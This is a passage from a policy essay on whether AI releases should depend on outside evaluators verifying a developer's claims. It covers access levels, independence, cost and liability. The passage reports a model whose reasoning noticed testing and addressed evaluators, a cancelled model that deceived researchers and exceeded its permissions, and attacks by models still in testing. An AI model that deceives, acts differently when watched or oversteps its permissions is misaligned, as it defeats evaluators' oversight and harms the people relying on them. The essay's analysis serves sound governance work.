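All four arguments depend on an outsider being able to check whether a developer's claims are true. The outsider first needs access, which comes in roughly three levels.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | What the evaluator can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | The ability to send prompts and read answers, plus published documents | How the product responds to the evaluator's own prompts |
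| Grey box | Also versions with fewer safeguards, the model's raw reasoning, and some unpublished test results | What the model can do when it doesn't refuse, and whether its reasoning mentions being tested |
| White box | Also the weights, the model's internal computation, and details of its training | Whether extra training brings out a hidden ability, and whether test questions were in the training data |

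With black-box access, an evaluator who asks for weapon instructions and gets a refusal can't tell whether the model is unable to produce them or only refuses to. A refusal may be enough for a hosted product, where it protects people, but not for open weights, because someone can train it away. White-box access is therefore easiest to justify when a decision to publish the weights depends on the evaluation.

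Access to a model's raw reasoning can change how evaluators interpret a good score. Apollo Research found in October 2026 that Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon misbehaved significantly less than earlier models. But Argon's reasoning also mentioned being tested more often, and once included the line "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought". Apollo reported that this reduced its confidence in the improvement. An evaluator who saw only Argon's final answers might have reported the better score without this reason to doubt it.

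Evaluators also need enough independence to publish bad news. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an exercise in which companies gave METR unusually deep access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning, and to a wide range of private information. However, the companies approved which private information METR could disclose, so readers can't know what it had to leave out. A regulator using such a report to decide on a release would at least need to see the private version.

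OpenAI began a more intensive arrangement in November 2026. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the four outside groups that will work with the company. The protocols cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks on site examining how well the company's own tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. This is useful because a regulator can't repeat every test but can learn which ones to trust.

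OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that the pilot doesn't fulfil the pledge. A company that offers access voluntarily can also reduce it, which is a good reason to put the terms in law if a release depends on them.

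OpenAI has also published principles for outside assessors. One is that the company should have time to fix problems before the assessor publishes them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This is normal practice in computer security, where an early announcement would help attackers. The delay is harder to defend when the finding is about deception and the company releases the model before the assessor can publish. A condition of release could avoid this problem by letting the regulator see the finding at once and the public see it later.

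Some evaluators have no agreement with the company. Bommasani and colleagues note that companies' terms of use often prohibit safety research, so a researcher who finds a flaw risks a ban or a lawsuit. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter in March 2024 asking for legal protection. Such protection would let thousands of people look for flaws, far more than any company could hire, although most would have only black-box access.

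The last requirement is time. An evaluator running 3,000 two-hour agent tasks, 100 at a time, would need 60 hours. Reading 5% of the records, at half an hour each, would take another 75 hours, or about a week for two people. Two weeks of access would be enough to do this once, but not to repeat it if the company changed the safeguards on day ten. OpenAI made a similar change to GPT-5.5's safeguards after AISI had tested them.

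Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, warned in 2025 that outside evaluators already faced significant restrictions on access and that tighter security would add to them. Evaluators could work on a company's premises so that the weights never leave the building. They would then depend on the company's computers, staff and goodwill, so the law would have to specify what happens if the company delays a request.

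### Cost, secrecy and false assurance

A compulsory check would burden small developers most. If it cost $300,000, a company with revenue of $500 million would spend 0.06% of a year's revenue on it, while a research group with a budget of $1 million would spend 30% of its budget. Bommasani and colleagues reply that sharing the information costs little because companies already produce much of it for their own use. That is true of a laboratory that writes a 200-page system card, but not of three volunteers who have never run a safety test.

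Lawmakers can exempt small developers with a threshold like SB 53's. But a powerful open-weight model may come from a group with little income, and the irreversibility argument applies most strongly to such models. It would be fairer for a public evaluator to pay for testing the model than to exempt the group or put it out of business. The California report suggests that states could use the expertise of federal AI institutions for standard risk evaluations, which would make this easier to organise.

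The conflict with secrecy is less serious than it looks, because the thesis requires that a named party be able to establish a property, and that party need not be the public. Bommasani and colleagues suggest publishing what competitors already know, and giving sensitive commercial information to the government if the government can keep it safe. They would also warn the companies that can fix a specific vulnerability before announcing it. These rules are sensible for documents, but weights are harder to protect. A copy on an evaluator's computer is another copy to steal, which favours testing on site.

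False assurance is a more troubling objection. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 models are dangerous and deployers' own tests catch half of them, so 25 get through. A government then introduces a test that catches 30 of the 50. If deployers keep testing, they catch half of the remaining 20 and 10 get through. If they see the official approval and stop testing, 20 get through, only five fewer than before. And if they stop testing when the official test catches only 20 of the 50, 30 get through, five more than with no official test.

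There is little evidence about how deployers would react, though the datasheet in Boyd's experiment reassured one engineer too early. Evaluators can reduce the danger of false reassurance by reporting what they tested and how sure they are, as Apollo did for Argon, instead of giving a pass. Apollo added that Argon had scored close to the maximum on its tests for sabotage ability, which made Apollo less confident about the upper limit of what the model could do. That caveat gives deployers a reason to keep testing, which a pass would have suggested was unnecessary.

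### Delay, liability and monitoring

GovAI examined 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK, compared with the United States. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, usually data protection law. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any releases, and it found no delayed or withheld public releases in the first five months of 2026.

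These figures are reassuring about documentation rules but are weak evidence about the effects of a real condition of release. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models applied for only ten months of the period, and the AI Office could not yet enforce them. The rules also do not make companies wait for outside approval before release. The data protection cases are a better warning, because they show that companies do hold back products when they are unsure what a regulator will accept.

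The delay from a fixed review period is also easy to misjudge, because it doesn't accumulate across releases. Suppose a developer releases a new model every two months and each one needs a month of review. The developer can work on the next model during the review, so releases still come every two months, each a month later than it would have been. Users are always one month behind, but they don't lose half of each model's useful life. The delay matters a great deal if the new model finds security flaws that attackers are already exploiting, and very little if it writes slightly better emails.

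A regulator can make exceptions for urgent cases. Bommasani and colleagues cite US pesticide rules, which include conditional registration and emergency exemptions so that farmers don't lose crops while they wait for approval. An AI regulator could similarly let hospitals or security teams use a model early, while its review continues.

An alternative is to let companies release what they like and make them pay for harm. Unlike a list of named properties, liability also covers dangers that no legislator thought of. But a company can't pay more than it has. A developer with $50 million faces the same maximum loss whether its model does $50 million or $5 billion of damage, so liability gives it too little reason to prevent the larger harm.

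Courts also deal with one case at a time. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, wrote a program to count the computers on the internet, and within a day it got out of control and compromised 5–10% of them. Bommasani and colleagues recount that a court convicted Morris, but the weaknesses his program had exposed remained as the internet grew into a commercial network. Liability can still work alongside checks. Moses notes that under California's SB 813, a voluntary audit is relevant evidence, but not a complete defence, if someone later sues the company. A company therefore has a reason to pay for an audit.

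The other alternative is to monitor models after release. The California report recommends a system for reporting harmful incidents, like those for aircraft and vaccines. Regulators would not have to list every danger in advance, and companies would have to report only when something went wrong. Monitoring is better than pre-release testing for finding a hosted model's unexpected effects because it draws on real use. But it comes too late for irreversible harms, and developers of open-weight models usually can't see how people use them. Bommasani and colleagues present reporting as a supplement to other risk assessments.

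### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, then its newest model, because of what it had observed. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company confirmed it would not release the model, which it had planned to launch in October. Drawing on reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*, Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive the company's researchers and acted beyond the tasks it had been given.

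Opponents of a legal condition can fairly claim this as a success for voluntary restraint. The developer tested the model, disliked the result and gave up a product that people would have paid for. There was another such case that summer. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported in August that the company had paused parts of its work on the original Astra, perhaps the first time a leading laboratory had publicly slowed a model because of cybersecurity concerns.

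Only OpenAI could apply its standard for release, and only OpenAI knew exactly what that standard was. No law required a system card for a model the company never released, so outsiders can't compare GPT-6.1's test results with those of the Astra model already on sale. One cancelled release shows that a company can restrain itself, but outsiders can't tell how many other models, at any company, did equally badly and were released anyway.

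The case also shows a weakness in the thesis. OpenAI had apparently established that the model deceived people and exceeded its permissions. If a regulator could have established the same thing, OpenAI would have met the observability condition and could have released the model. As Moses puts it, "nothing sets a substantive standard a frontier model must meet before release". Without such a standard, the only pressure would have come from customers who read the findings, and they don't bear all the harm.

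A workable law would therefore need a second condition that limits, for example, how often a model may exceed its permissions in a specified test. Observability would still have to come first, because a regulator needs measurements to enforce a limit. The limit would also cover a case that the GPT-6.1 story leaves open, in which a less careful company gets similar results and calls them acceptable.

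### Harm by models in testing

The July attack on Hugging Face came from models still in testing, so, like SB 53, a condition of release would not have covered it. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said California should have adopted the earlier bill that the governor vetoed (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

The models may have been more dangerous in the laboratory than they would have been on the market. After retesting its safeguards, OpenAI concluded that those on its released products at the time would have prevented the incident. This is the company's own judgement, but it is plausible, because developers often remove safeguards to find out what a model can do. In that case, a check at release would test the model with its safeguards in place, months after it had run without them.

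One response is to apply the condition when a developer first gives a model access to tools and networks, or when a model passes a certain level of ability, instead of at release. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes shared safety standards and limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, which would affect development as well as sales. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, that would make companies report how they use AI to develop new models, even if no product followed.

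An outsider can't approve every experiment. A laboratory may produce hundreds of slightly different versions of a model in a month, and most last only a few days. If each needed a two-week evaluation, research, including safety research, would almost stop.

It would be more practical to inspect the test environment where the laboratory runs its experiments. An outside inspector could try to break out of it, confirm that it cuts off any model that reaches the open internet, and check that a system outside the model's control keeps the logs. One inspection could cover every model run there until the laboratory changes the environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, lists the security of its research environments and wider monitoring of models' reasoning among the company's responses to the attack. An inspector could test both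 before the next experimental model goes online, whether or not the company intends to sell it.
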